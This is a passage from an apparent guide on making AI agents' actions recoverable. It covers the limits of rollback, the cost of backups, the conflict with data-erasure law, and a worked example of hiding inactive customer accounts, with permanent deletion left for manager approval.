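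A payment to another company is similar, because the payer can save its own account records but can't make the recipient return the money. Physical effects can also remain after an action is reversed. If an agent switches off a refrigerator and the vaccines inside spoil, switching it back on doesn't make them usable. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for agent security, saves the system's state before destructive actions but still calls for human approval of irreversible actions on outside systems.

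Research on managing an agent's memory and state covers undoing changes less than other parts of the subject. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works in this area, found some form of rollback in only 27, and undoing effects outside the agent was even rarer.

Making actions recoverable has drawbacks even where it works. A one-hour delay on every email would make an agent useless for live customer support. Daily copies of a 500-gigabyte database, kept for 30 days, take up 15 terabytes unless the company stores only the changes. Saving just the records that a call will alter takes much less space, but it works only if the company has predicted the call's effect correctly.

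Keeping copies can also conflict with a duty to delete data. EU data protection law, for example, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. A company that restores last month's backup may bring back customer data it has since erased. It therefore needs a limit on how long it keeps copies, and a list of erasures to repeat after any restoration.

### A recoverable version of the customer deletion

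The company with 412 inactive customers doesn't need to begin by deleting anything. Its agent can hide the accounts instead:

```
tool:   run_sql
query:  UPDATE customers SET hidden_by = 'job-17'
        WHERE last_active < '2024-12-01' AND hidden_by IS NULL
```

The accounts disappear from the customer list, but the invoices stay. To undo the change, the harness clears the label from every account marked `job-17`. It doesn't touch accounts that somebody hid earlier for another reason, or any address that a colleague has corrected since. The action is R1 if the company has rehearsed the undo, no customer logs in with these accounts, and hiding an account doesn't trigger an email. In that case, the agent can proceed and notify the manager.

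The company then waits 35 days, long enough to include a monthly billing run. If a customer returns, staff unhide that account. After the wait, the harness recalculates which accounts remain and what deleting them would remove, then asks the manager once about permanent deletion, which is still R4.

The manager answers one question either way, but after 35 days, the manager knows whether anyone has missed the accounts. If the agent hid the wrong ones, the company has lost a few minutes. The manager can also consider the invoices separately, since tax rules may require the company to keep them for years. If one of the 412 customers has asked the company to erase their data, the harness should ask the manager about that deletion immediately instead of waiting.
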